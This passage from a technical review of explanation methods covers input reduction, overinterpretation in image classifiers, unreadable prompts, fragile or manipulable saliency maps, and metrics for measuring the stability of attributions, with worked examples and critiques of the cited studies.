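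Even if the true share is lower, a test that shortens only the question cannot distinguish a model that ignores the question from one that finds most of its evidence elsewhere. Researchers could run the model once with no question to find the examples where the passage alone decides the answer, and set those aside. The passage can't explain every case, because Feng and colleagues saw similar reductions in sentiment analysis and quiz questions, which have only one input.

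### Accidental cues in the dataset

Crowd workers wrote the SNLI hypotheses, and their writing habits created patterns that hint at the labels. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model can learn to predict SNLI labels from these patterns without seeing the premises. If a hypothesis is cut to one word and the prediction stays the same, that word might be one of these patterns. Feng and colleagues attribute their results mainly to poor uncertainty estimates, but their experiments do not separate the two causes.

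Longpre and colleagues looked for accidental cues in question answering by comparing models trained on different datasets. They reasoned that such a cue comes from the way people built one dataset, so a model trained on another should not rely on it. Their six training sets came from very different sources, including crowd workers' questions about Wikipedia articles, logged search queries and clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. When BERT models trained on the other five datasets reduced SQuAD questions to fragments, these overlapped with the SQuAD model's fragments by 35.0% on average, compared with 12.8% for random fragments. For SearchQA, the *Jeopardy!* dataset, the overlap was only 16.0%, compared with 11.6% for random fragments. With XLNet, the fragments from a model trained on SQuAD overlapped with the SearchQA fragments by 22.7%, less than the 26.3% for random deletion.

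Models trained on one dataset could also often answer from another model's fragments. This is good evidence that the models don't rely on cues peculiar to one dataset, but weaker evidence that they don't rely on shortcuts in general. In all six datasets the passage contains the answer, so a rule such as "for a question with 'when', choose the most prominent date" would work on every one and still fail on a passage that does not contain the answer.

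Longpre and colleagues also tested whether models do better when trained to be less confident on fragments. They trained BERT on equal numbers of normal questions and fragments, using an entropy term like that of Feng and colleagues to lower its confidence on the fragments. The new fragments were longer, and people's F1 score on them rose from 41.6 to 60.7. If the old fragments had contained misleading cues, this training should have helped the models on new kinds of data. Instead, average F1 fell by 0.2 on the dataset used for training and by 2.7 (±1.1) across twelve datasets from outside the training domain. On Adversarial SQuAD, whose passages contain distracting sentences, it fell by 0.6.

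Longpre and colleagues suggest that the fragments may contain useful signals that people can't interpret. However, individual results varied considerably around the averages. The model trained on SearchQA lost 5.9 points outside its domain and the one trained on HotpotQA lost 0.6, while the SQuAD model gained 3.1 points on Adversarial SQuAD. The study also didn't include a model trained to have low confidence on random fragments, so some of the loss may come from the entropy term rather than from losing any signal in the fragments. F1 also measures only whether the answer was right, while the penalty was meant to make the model's confidence more reliable. A model could lose two or three points of F1 while its confidence became a much better indicator of when it was guessing.

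### Images with 95% of the pixels masked

The same dispute arose over images, where experiments can go further because an image has many more features to remove. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied the method of sufficient input subsets to image classifiers. This method had earlier found several separate reasons for one beer rating. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a model finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people.

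One of their datasets was CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. For each image, they masked one pixel at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its predicted class, until only 5% of the pixels (about 51 of 1,024) were left. They set the masked pixels to the average value over all images. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of three kinds of network.

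| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full images | full images | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| full images | selected 5% of pixels | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| full images | random 5% of pixels | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| selected 5% of pixels | selected 5% of pixels | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| random 5% of pixels | random 5% of pixels | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

The second row is the counterpart of input reduction. The networks classified the remnants about as well as the whole images and were slightly more confident about them. Four people classified 19.2% of such remnants correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The third row matches BERT's poor score on random fragments. Given a random 5% of the pixels, the networks performed at chance, so their success again depended on which pixels were selected.

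Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the remnants to test whether the confidence was merely a calibration problem. These networks did as well on the remnants of test images as ordinary networks do on full images (fourth row). Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels contain valid statistical patterns that extend to new images from the same source.

The positions of the surviving pixels may also explain the result, because they can reveal the label even if the colours do not. Which pixels survive depends on the class that the first network predicted, and that prediction is right more than nine times out of ten. As an extreme case, suppose someone keeps only the top left pixel of every image that the network labels a cat, and only the pixel beside it of every image it labels a dog. A new network could learn this code and match the old one without learning anything about cats.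 Carter and colleagues used the predicted class instead of the true one so that misclassified images would not reveal their true labels. That should stop the new network from correcting the old one's mistakes, but it does not stop it from copying the old one's answers. Random pixels carry no such code, so the 50% to 54% in the last row, still five times the chance level, is the safer estimate of how much real signal there is in 5% of an image.

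Another result is evidence against the idea that the remnants contain a pattern every network learns. One ResNet18 classified its own remnants with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same full images from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on them. ResNet20 and VGG16 networks reached 29.2% and 27.5%. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that the dataset contains many usable patterns and that each network learns different ones. The gap could also arise because the search for remnants exploits the quirks of one network. Feng and colleagues' reduced SNLI inputs transferred to a second model far better, though keeping the full premises may have helped.

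Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, gave a direct reason to suspect the search for sufficient subsets. They used vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs. They paired four random images with each of five random labels, including gibbon, shovel and common iguana. For all twenty pairs, they found a sparse set of pixels that the model assigned to the random label with more than 90% confidence.

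If a subset of a photograph's pixels makes the model confidently predict "shovel", that subset cannot explain why the model gave the full photograph a different label. If a search can find a sufficient subset for any label, finding one for the predicted label is weak evidence of how the model reached its prediction. Chefer and colleagues therefore compare the method to an adversarial attack. The demonstration covers only twenty cases and uses a different type of network from those of Carter and colleagues. Even so, a subset can be sufficient for a label without the model having used it. Comparing how many pixels the predicted label and a random label each need would be more informative, because a label with real support in the image should need fewer.

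The number of possible subsets probably explains part of the difference between images and text. There are more than 10⁸⁰ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, but only 2,048 subsets of an eleven-word question. With so many pixel subsets, some are likely to trigger almost any label. A search over a short question is much less likely to find a match by chance, so a text fragment that keeps the prediction is somewhat better evidence that its words matter to the model. The equivalent control for text would be to shorten a question while trying to reach an answer the model did not originally give.

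Overinterpretation can still be harmful. Carter and colleagues found that images the networks misclassified had smaller sufficient subsets than images they classified correctly, although the networks were less confident about the misclassified ones. They also trained and tested networks with a random 20% of the pixels blanked out, so that missing pixels were familiar. These networks needed more pixels to reach a given confidence. With this training, ResNet20's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 91.0% on normal images but rose from 69.4% to 75.5% on images with noise, blur and other corruptions. This fits the view that unfamiliar inputs cause much of the problem.

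### Language models and prompts that people can't read

Large language models allow a stronger test of whether unreadable text can contain real signal, because the test can require correct answers to new questions instead of an unchanged answer to an old one. In *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) deleted tokens (words or pieces of words) from the worked examples that show a model how to do a task. They used an evolutionary search, which made many copies of a prompt, deleted a few random tokens from each, kept the copies that worked best on a small set of labelled examples, and repeated the process. They then measured accuracy on separate test data.

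With one worked example per prompt, the average accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on six classification tasks rose from 69.6% to 77.5% after a search deleted 52.9% of the prompt and left it looking like gibberish. In an earlier trial, deleting words from a grammatical instruction for arithmetic problems left "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer" and raised the accuracy of InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, from 81.5% to 86.7%.

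Overconfidence can't produce these gains, because higher confidence alone does not make a model more accurate on new questions. But the prompt only supplies instructions, and Wang and colleagues left the text to be classified whole, so the model still had all the evidence it needed to answer. Most of the gain also did not depend on the gibberish. A greedier search that deleted only 8.7% of the prompt reached 75.3%, and another method that rewrites instructions in ordinary language reached 75.8%.

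Many of the pruned prompts kept the label words, which is easy to understand because removing them lowered accuracy slightly on average. When Wang and colleagues replaced the label words with arbitrary ones, the full prompts performed near chance, but some pruned versions did almost as well as prompts with sensible labels. This is harder to explain, and they offer no mechanism. The method is also fragile, since on SNLI the final accuracy ranged from 60.8% to 75.1% with small differences in prompt layout.

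In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) turned normal sentences into unreadable strings. They shuffled each sentence's words and inserted exclamation marks. A search then replaced one token at a time to maximise the probability that two small models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, would translate the string back into the original sentence. The results mix fragments of words, code and punctuation.

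They then asked other models ordinary questions about these strings. One set was about invented entities, so no model could answer from memory. Five models that were not used in the search, including GPT-4o, averaged 98% on the normal text, 80% on the unnatural version and 54% on the shuffled starting point. On 100 simple arithmetic problems, the averages were 88%, 54% and 27%. Guessing rarely solves an arithmetic problem, so the strings must contain information that models not used in the search can also use.

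It is less clear how much of that information is invisible to people. One arithmetic problem is about seven starfish with five arms each and one seastar with fourteen. The unnatural version still contains "7", "5", "14", "starfish", "seastar" and "arms", scattered among other tokens. Duan and colleagues conclude that models filter out the irrelevant tokens and infer the meaning from the rest. A patient reader might also do this to some extent, but their main comparison was with shuffled text, not human readers.

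Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 1,000 instructions in unnatural form. These models won an average of 49.71% of head-to-head comparisons against models trained on the normal instructions. The instructions may matter little in such training, so this near tie does not prove that the strings teach as well as plain English. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Llama-3-8B scored 0.530 after training on the normal instructions, 0.579 after training on the unnatural ones and 0.604 after training with the instructions left empty.

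These experiments show that text that looks meaningless can be informative to a model, but they don't show that reduced inputs are. Duan and colleagues selected strings from which models could recover the whole original, whereas input reduction deletes information and checks only that one answer survives. Nobody could recover "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from "did". With fragments that short, the model is more likely making a good guess from the passage with too much confidence. Longer fragments such as "Where did practice Super?" may well contain usable information, since "where" and "practice" indicate the right kind of answer, but they don't justify 84% confidence in one team's training ground over the other's.

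Wang and colleagues also tried using attribution methods to choose which tokens to delete, but none did so reliably. In their simpler greedy searches, deleting tokens in different random orders produced different prompts and markedly different accuracies, so the effect of deleting a token depends on which others are already gone. Attribution methods may have been unreliable because scores computed on the full prompt do not account for this dependence and may no longer apply after a few deletions.

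## Explanations that change while the prediction stays the same

Feng and colleagues redrew the heatmap at each step of input reduction and found that attribution scores can stop applying after a single deletion. They distinguish first-order sensitivity, which is how much a small change in the input changes the prediction, from second-order sensitivity, which is how much it changes the attribution. Gradients and leave-one-out scores measure first-order sensitivity. When second-order sensitivity is high, a heatmap can change a great deal while the model gives the same answer with much the same confidence.

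### The question about QuickBooks

Their example is a SQuAD question about a contest that QuickBooks ran for small businesses. In the passage, Death Wish Coffee beat nine other contenders to a free advertisement. The question was "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?", and input reduction deleted "contest" and then "QuickBooks". Before it deleted "QuickBooks", "advertisement" was the most important word in the leave-one-out heatmap. Afterwards "advertisement" was the least important, so the procedure deleted it next, and the model's answer stayed the same.

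Four confidence values are enough to produce such a swing. Feng and colleagues published a heatmap for this example rather than the scores behind it, so these numbers are invented:

| Deleted from "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks?" | Confidence |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.9 |
| "QuickBooks" | 0.9 |
| "advertisement" | 0.4 |
| both words | 0.9 |

At first "QuickBooks" scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 and "advertisement" scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Once "QuickBooks" has gone, "advertisement" scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. In general, deleting word j lowers the score of word i by

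f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ) − f(x₋ⱼ) + f(x₋ᵢⱼ)

where x₋ᵢⱼ is the input without either word. This quantity measures the interaction between the two words. For the phrase "very good" it equals 1, the size of the vg term. Leave-one-out on the full question misses it, because it never deletes both words.

If the real scores resembled these, the model was less confident about "What company won free due to QuickBooks?" than about the same fragment without "QuickBooks". Perhaps the name draws the model towards a wrong answer once "advertisement" is missing. The scores may also have all been close to zero, and then a tiny change in confidence could have moved "advertisement" from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

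### The product of two inputs

The function f = x₁x₂ shows how a gradient can change while the output stays the same. Its gradient is (x₂, x₁), so at the point (1, 0) the output is 0 and the gradient is (0, 1). Setting x₁ to 0 leaves the output at 0 but changes the gradient to (0, 0). The zero slope for x₁ at (1, 0) is correct, since changing x₁ alone doesn't affect the output there. But x₁ also controls how strongly the output responds to x₂, which the gradient at one point doesn't show.

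For a small change δ in the input of a smooth function,

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hδ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for feature i changes as feature j changes. For the product, H has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. The change δ = (−1, 0) therefore gives Hδ = (0, −1), which is exactly the difference between the two gradients. A linear model has a Hessian of zero and the same gradient everywhere. The more sharply a function curves, the more its gradient can change over a given distance.

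Gradient times input, leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline all give both features a score of 0 at both points, so the function's curvature doesn't make every attribution method unstable.

### Fragile maps of images

Much of the early evidence comes from experiments on image classifiers between 2017 and 2019, so the exact figures may not carry over to current models.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly. They searched for changes too slight to see that would alter the attribution map but not the predicted class. They tested the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which scores features by comparing the network's internal activity with its activity on a reference input. They found such changes for all three methods, though Integrated Gradients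 was the hardest to shift. In one photograph of a truck, the focus of the map moved to a cloud above it.

Random noise also changed the scores. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved each pixel up or down by 8 units, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. An ImageNet network typically reads about 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated maps would share only about 2% of their top 1,000. The low overlap overstates the visible change, because the noise mainly disturbed small patches and left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. Noise therefore matters less to someone who only wants to know which object the map highlights than to someone who relies on individual pixels.

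Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to curvature combined with a large number of inputs. Their simplest case is a weighted sum passed through a curved function, S = g(w·x). A small change δ alters every gradient score by the same proportion,

(w·δ) g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

If each input value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w·δ is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if the weights are equal and their squares add up to 1, w·δ is about 55ε. If the signs were random, w·δ would typically be about ε in size, because most of the small effects would cancel.

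This case explains why many tiny changes can have a large effect, but not why the map rearranges. Every score changes by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. Ghorbani and colleagues also divide each map by its total before comparing maps, which would cancel the change. A map can rearrange only if there are at least two such units with different weights, so that a small change can strengthen one and weaken the other.

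They also found that the direction in input space that changes the map fastest tends to be roughly perpendicular to the direction that changes the prediction fastest. Unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so this is weak evidence of any special relationship, but it does help explain how a search can change the map without changing the prediction. Feng and colleagues shifted the heatmap just by deleting the word with the least effect, without searching for a change that would shift it.

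### Curvature and smoothing

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) showed that someone can also choose what the new map looks like. For each of six attribution methods, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues altered 100 images almost imperceptibly so that each image's map resembled the map of a different image. A photograph of a dog, for instance, received the map of a cat. VGG-16's predicted class did not change for any image, and its class probabilities typically changed by around 0.001 in total. Three other networks gave comparable results.

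Their explanation is geometric. All the inputs that produce the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. If the contour is straight, moving along it does not change the gradient's direction. On a circular contour of radius 10, a step of 0.05 turns the gradient by about 0.3 degrees, while on a circle of radius 0.1 the same step turns it by about 29 degrees. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

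‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| d(p, p₀) ≤ βC d(p, p₀)

Here h is the gradient scaled to length 1, p and p₀ are nearby inputs with the same output, and d is the distance between them along the surface. λ_max is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood, and C depends on the network's weights. β is a parameter of softplus, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)), which is a smooth approximation to the ReLU function, max(0, z), that these networks apply throughout. Softplus rounds ReLU's sharp corner at zero, and a smaller β rounds it more.

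The bound is an upper limit, so when it is large, explanations can be unstable but need not be. The distance along a curved surface can also be much longer than the straight line between two inputs, so images that look identical may have very different explanation maps. For a true ReLU network, β is infinite and the bound gives no limit. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) extends the underlying limit on the Hessian to ReLU networks, using only their weights.

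Corners also complicate the Hessian argument. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero almost everywhere and its gradient changes only by jumping where two pieces meet. For example, a ReLU network can compute max(x₁, x₂) as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the gradient of this function jumps where x₁ = x₂. The function's output is 1.01 at both points in the table, and each cell gives the scores of x₁ and x₂.

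| Method | At (1.01, 1.00) | At (1.00, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 1.01, 0 | 0, 1.01 |
| Leave-one-out, replacing with zero | 0.01, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| Shapley values, replacing with zero | 0.51, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 |

The gradient and Integrated Gradients move all the credit from one feature to the other, while the leave-one-out and Shapley scores change by only 0.01. But the ranking reverses in all four rows, so leave-one-out looks stable if the metric compares scores and unstable if it compares rankings.

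*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) derives limits on how far attributions based on removing features can move. Leave-one-out shows the basic reason, since each of its scores is the difference between two outputs. If the output changes by at most L per unit of change in the input, an input change of size ‖δ‖ moves each output by at most L‖δ‖, and the score by at most 2L‖δ‖. Leave-one-out therefore needs only a limit on the model's slope to be stable, while the gradient needs a limit on the model's curvature. These limits give little reassurance when a word is deleted, because that is not a small change to the input, and the QuickBooks heatmap shifted even though it used leave-one-out.

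To reduce the instability, Dombrowski and colleagues compute the explanation from a copy of the network that replaces ReLU with softplus (β around 1), while the original network still makes the predictions. On manipulated images, the softplus copy recovered the original maps, and SmoothGrad had a similar effect. For a one-layer network, they prove that the softplus gradient equals the average ReLU gradient under a particular kind of random noise. The softplus copy needs one forward and backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. Someone who knows about the smoothing can still target it directly, but both methods were much harder to manipulate than the plain gradient.

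The softplus copy is a different function from the network that made the prediction, so its maps may be less faithful. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) instead reduces the curvature of the predicting network itself. It uses a modified softplus, learns β during training, and penalizes large values of β.

### A shift that the network cancels out

Curvature cannot explain the result of Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer to compensate. If m is the shift, w the weights of a first-layer unit and b its constant, then

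w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

The two networks give the same output for every digit and have identical gradients, but gradient times input produced different maps because the shift changes the pixel values that multiply the gradient. In a one-pixel network with f = 2x, white has the value 1 and black has the value 0, so white scores 2 and black scores 0. After the shift, the function is f = 2x + 2, white has the value 0 and black has the value −1, so white scores 0 and black scores −2.

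The Integrated Gradients map with a baseline of zero also changed, because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. A baseline of the darkest pixel value gave the same map for both networks. Kindermans and colleagues then made the maps differ even with this baseline, by adding a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant. With another pattern, they made a hand-drawn cat appear in the map for a digit. SmoothGrad didn't help, because it averages maps from a method with the same weakness.

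If the shift is known, Integrated Gradients can be corrected exactly by moving the baseline by the same amount as the data. This keeps the path and the slopes along it the same, so the scores cannot change. The error comes from keeping the baseline fixed after its meaning has changed, not from the model.

### Whether the model or the method is responsible

Ghorbani and colleagues do not think their results show a fault in the attribution methods. The gradient correctly measures the network's response at both the original and the altered image, and the maps differ because those responses differ. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) likewise argue that a changed attribution does not prove a method unreliable, because the model's reasoning may have changed. They point out that with only two possible labels, even random reasoning would give the same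 prediction half the time.

Ju and colleagues built a two-part sentiment classifier to observe changes in reasoning without using an attribution method. One part selects about 20% of the words in a sentence, and the other makes the prediction from those words alone. They then replaced 10% of the words in each sentence, keeping its meaning and the prediction the same, and searched for the version that changed the selection most. For 31.8% of sentences, they found a version whose selected words had nothing in common with the original selection, even when they counted synonyms as the same word. When they replaced 20% of the words, they found such a version for 50.5% of sentences.

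This is good evidence against assuming that a model reasons similarly whenever similar inputs get the same prediction. It doesn't show how often a change in reasoning explains a shifting heatmap, because the search looked for the worst case and the classifier has an unusual design. The sentences in this dataset average only 19 words, and the classifier selects about four of them. If several words in a review support the same prediction, it may switch between them for little reason.

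*Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy* (Tang, Chen and Ji, 2022) tried to determine whether unstable explanations come from the model or the explanation method. Tang and colleagues added random noise to the model's output probabilities before passing them to LIME and two sampling approximations of Shapley values. The word rankings did not change, but they did when noise was added to the input, so Tang and colleagues conclude that the model is the primary source of instability.

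Their test may not have been able to give any other result. If they used the same noise for all the altered texts behind one explanation, it shifted and rescaled every probability in the same way, which normally leaves the ranking of the words unchanged. Drawing new noise for each text should have scrambled the ranking at the strongest level, a variance of 1, since probabilities only range from 0 to 1. The rankings stayed perfectly steady, which suggests that they reused the same noise for each explanation's texts.

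A more direct check is to rerun a sampling method on an unchanged input. LIME draws its altered inputs at random, and *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) calls LIME's explanations stable if repeated runs give statistically equal results. If the scores vary as much between repeated runs as between the original input and a changed one, the difference is probably noise. A larger sample reduces the noise, though *BayLIME* (2020) warns that the extra model runs may be impractical. Halving the noise usually takes four times as many samples. Fixing the random seed makes repeated runs identical, but this hides the noise without reducing it. The plain gradient and exact leave-one-out involve no sampling, so sampling noise can't explain a change in their scores.

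Repeated runs can also agree on a misleading answer. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* ran LIME 100 times on each of several points in artificial data whose locally important features were known. LIME sometimes chose features that did not matter near the point. In one case, sampling ten times closer to the point recovered much of the correct signal. With the original setting, LIME had fitted one linear model to too wide a region, and a larger sample would only have estimated that poor approximation more precisely.

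Once noise and a misplaced baseline are ruled out, one can test whether the model's response to a feature has changed by altering that feature at both inputs. For f = x₁x₂, raising x₂ by 0.1 increases the output by 0.1 at (1, 0) and has no effect at (0, 0), so the gradient is correct at both inputs. The QuickBooks shift needs no separate test, since each leave-one-out score already measures the effect of deleting a word.

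One can test whether a sum of separate scores describes the model well by deleting two features together and comparing the fall in confidence with the sum of their scores. In the invented QuickBooks example, the scores of 0 and 0.5 give a predicted fall of 0.5, but confidence doesn't fall at all. The error of 0.5 equals the drop in the score of "advertisement" when "QuickBooks" was deleted. These two quantities are always equal with leave-one-out, because the same formula gives both. The shifting heatmap therefore reflects a real change in how the model responds, and it would be a mistake to assume that the first heatmap still holds after other words are deleted.

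Explanations can also include the curvature. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) proves that this makes little difference for ReLU-type networks when the model is almost certain and there are many classes. At low confidence, the explanations with and without curvature can differ considerably, so a simple gradient map is less trustworthy there. Explanations can still change suddenly at high confidence, because the Hessian at a single point does not reflect a nearby corner like the one in max(x₁, x₂).

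## How the stability of an explanation is measured

Stability metrics differ in whether the input, the trained model or the explanation method's random seed is changed. The score also depends on how the distance between two explanations is measured and on which changes are tested, and either choice can determine whether a method looks stable.

### Changing the input

Many later metrics start from the local Lipschitz estimate of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. For an input x with attribution e(x), it is

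L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where x′ ranges over all inputs within a small distance ε of x, and ‖·‖ is the straight-line length of a list of numbers. The estimate is the furthest the explanation moves per unit of change in the input, so a low value means a stable explanation. For the plain gradient it reflects how sharply the model curves near x, and a linear model scores 0.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the worst neighbour with 200 evaluations, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run. The scores are lower limits because a longer search can only raise the maximum it finds, so the shorter search favoured LIME and SHAP. Even so, LIME was the most sensitive method on handwritten digits. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the search found a nearly identical image with a very different gradient map, although the network's confidence changed only from 0.7308 to 0.7307.

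Tiny changes make no sense for categorical data, such as the criminal records in the COMPAS dataset, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola instead take the maximum over real test examples within ε of x. This is easy to compute, but it misses instability between examples that the test set doesn't contain.

They don't give an ideal value for the estimate and use it only to compare methods. This comparison requires putting the scores on a common scale. If a method multiplied all its scores by ten, its heatmaps would look the same but its Lipschitz estimate would be ten times higher.

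The ratio also has no upper limit at a corner. For max(x₁, x₂), the gradient is (1, 0) at the point (1.01, 1.00) and (0, 1) at (1.00, 1.01), which gives a ratio of 100. If the two points are ten times closer together, the ratio is 1,000. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, avoid this by leaving out the division. Their max-sensitivity is

max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x

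The gradient changes by √2, or about 1.41, for both pairs of points. Max-sensitivity is finite if the scores are bounded, and random sampling can estimate it. It is never more than r times the largest Lipschitz ratio within radius r.

Smoothing an explanation tends to improve its score on both metrics. Yeh and colleagues prove that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs gives a max-sensitivity no higher than the average max-sensitivity around those inputs. On MNIST, SmoothGrad lowered the plain gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23. For gradient times input, it lowered max-sensitivity from 1.16 to 0.59 on ImageNet but left it at 1.15 on CIFAR-10. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) derives an upper limit on the Lipschitz ratio of SmoothGrad, equal to the model's steepest slope divided by 2σ, where σ is the size of the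 added noise. Doubling the noise halves this limit, regardless of how the extra blurring affects the map's accuracy.

### Comparing the explanation with the model's behaviour

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that the Lipschitz estimate assumes the model behaves in the same way on similar inputs. If its behaviour changes, a faithful explanation should change too. Their relative stability metrics therefore divide the change in the explanation by a change in the input or the model:

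max ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(D, ε_min)

The numerator divides each feature's change by its original score, so it measures percentage changes. The small constant ε_min prevents division by zero, and x′ must receive the same predicted label as x. There are three choices of D:

| Metric | D | An explanation scores well if it moves little compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Relative input stability | percentage change in the input features | the input |
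| Relative representation stability | percentage change in the activity of a hidden layer | the network's internal activity |
| Relative output stability | change in the logits, the raw class scores | the output |

A high value means an unstable explanation, despite the metrics' names. Measuring change as a percentage makes methods with different scales easier to compare, but it gives weight to features that hardly matter. A score that rises from 0.001 to 0.003 has changed by 200%, as much as one that rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

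Relative output stability divides by the change in the output, so its value depends on ε_min, the smallest denominator allowed, when two neighbours have the same output. For f = x₁x₂, the output is 1.01 at both (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01), and each gradient score changes by about 1%. Relative input stability is 1, because the inputs also change by about 1%. Relative output stability is 0.014 divided by ε_min, which is 141 if ε_min is 0.0001 and 14,100 if it is a hundred times smaller. Smooth functions of several inputs generally have such neighbours, so a thorough search would give a score that depends mainly on ε_min. Agarwal and colleagues tried only 50 random changes per input, which would rarely produce an exact tie.

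The metric is supposed to capture whether the network reached its answer in a different way, and hidden activity is closer to that. But some hidden units may have little influence on the output. If those units change a lot, D grows and the explanation looks more stable, even though nothing relevant to the prediction has changed.

Agarwal and colleagues tested six attribution methods and a random control on datasets about credit, bail and income. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the representation and output metrics, by an average of 12.7%. All the methods had their lowest median scores on the input metric, but medians can't be compared across metrics because each metric divides by a different quantity.

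### Changing the random seed

For methods that rely on random samples, such as LIME, the average distance between repeated explanations of the same input can serve as a stability score. Methods without sampling automatically score a perfect 0.

Seed noise also affects metrics that change the input. Suppose two LIME runs on the same image typically differ by 0.1. If someone compares two images that are 0.01 apart and uses a new seed for each, the Lipschitz ratio will be about 10, even if the model behaves identically on both. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (2024) warns that LIME's explanations of identical documents can vary enough to affect a similarity score.

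### Changing the trained model

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, test whether an explanation stays the same when the model is retrained on slightly different data. They divide the training data into five parts and train five models, leaving out a different part each time. For each image, they compare the explanation from the model trained without it with the explanations from the four models trained on it. The distance between two explanations is 1 − |ρ|, where ρ is the Spearman correlation between their rankings of the pixels.

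They sort these distances into two sets. S₌ holds the distances between models that both classified the image correctly, and S≠ holds the distances between models of which only one was correct. Their first measure, mean generalizability or MeGe, is

MeGe = 1 / (1 + the mean distance in S₌)

It is high when correct models give similar explanations. Their other measure, relative consistency or ReCo, is high when models that disagree about the label also give different explanations:

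ReCo = max over γ of [share of distances up to γ that come from S₌ + share of distances above γ that come from S≠ − 1]

For example, suppose S₌ contains the distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and S≠ contains 0.25, 0.6 and 0.7. With γ = 0.3, three of the four distances at or below the threshold come from S₌, and both distances above it come from S≠, which gives 0.75 + 1 − 1 = 0.75. No other threshold gives a higher value, so ReCo is 0.75. If a threshold separates the two sets completely, ReCo is 1.

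As a check, Fel and colleagues damaged the models by adding noise to the weights of up to 30% of the layers, or by training them on data with up to 30% wrong labels. Both measures fell as the damage increased. The measures are therefore useful for finding models with repeatable strategies, but their scores depend on the model as well as the explanation method. On CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad's ReCo was 0.15 for ordinary networks and 0.90 for networks whose output can't change faster than their input.

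Retraining can also change which evidence a model uses. The CIFAR-10 networks of Carter and colleagues were about equally accurate on full images, but mostly failed on each other's 5% pixel subsets. If two networks use different pixels, faithful explanations should differ and MeGe should be low. ReCo relies on the assumption that networks which disagree use different parts of the image. But two networks may both use an animal's eyes and predict different classes, and a heatmap shows only which parts of the image they used.

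Because the distance 1 − |ρ| uses an absolute value, it treats a completely reversed ranking as identical. With this distance, MeGe cannot fall below 0.5, but Fel and colleagues report 0.40 for the plain gradient and 0.36 for SmoothGrad on ImageNet. Their calculation must therefore differ from the formula. ReCo depends only on the order of the distances, so rescaling them would not affect it.

Fel and colleagues also caution that multiplying a map by the input can raise MeGe, because both models' maps are multiplied by the same image. Suppose two models have gradients of (1, 2) and (2, 1) for an image with pixel values 1 and 0.1. The gradients rank the pixels in opposite orders, but gradient times input gives (1, 0.2) and (2, 0.1), which rank them in the same order. On ImageNet, gradient times input had a MeGe of 0.50, compared with 0.40 for the plain gradient.

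### Stability of the prediction when features are added

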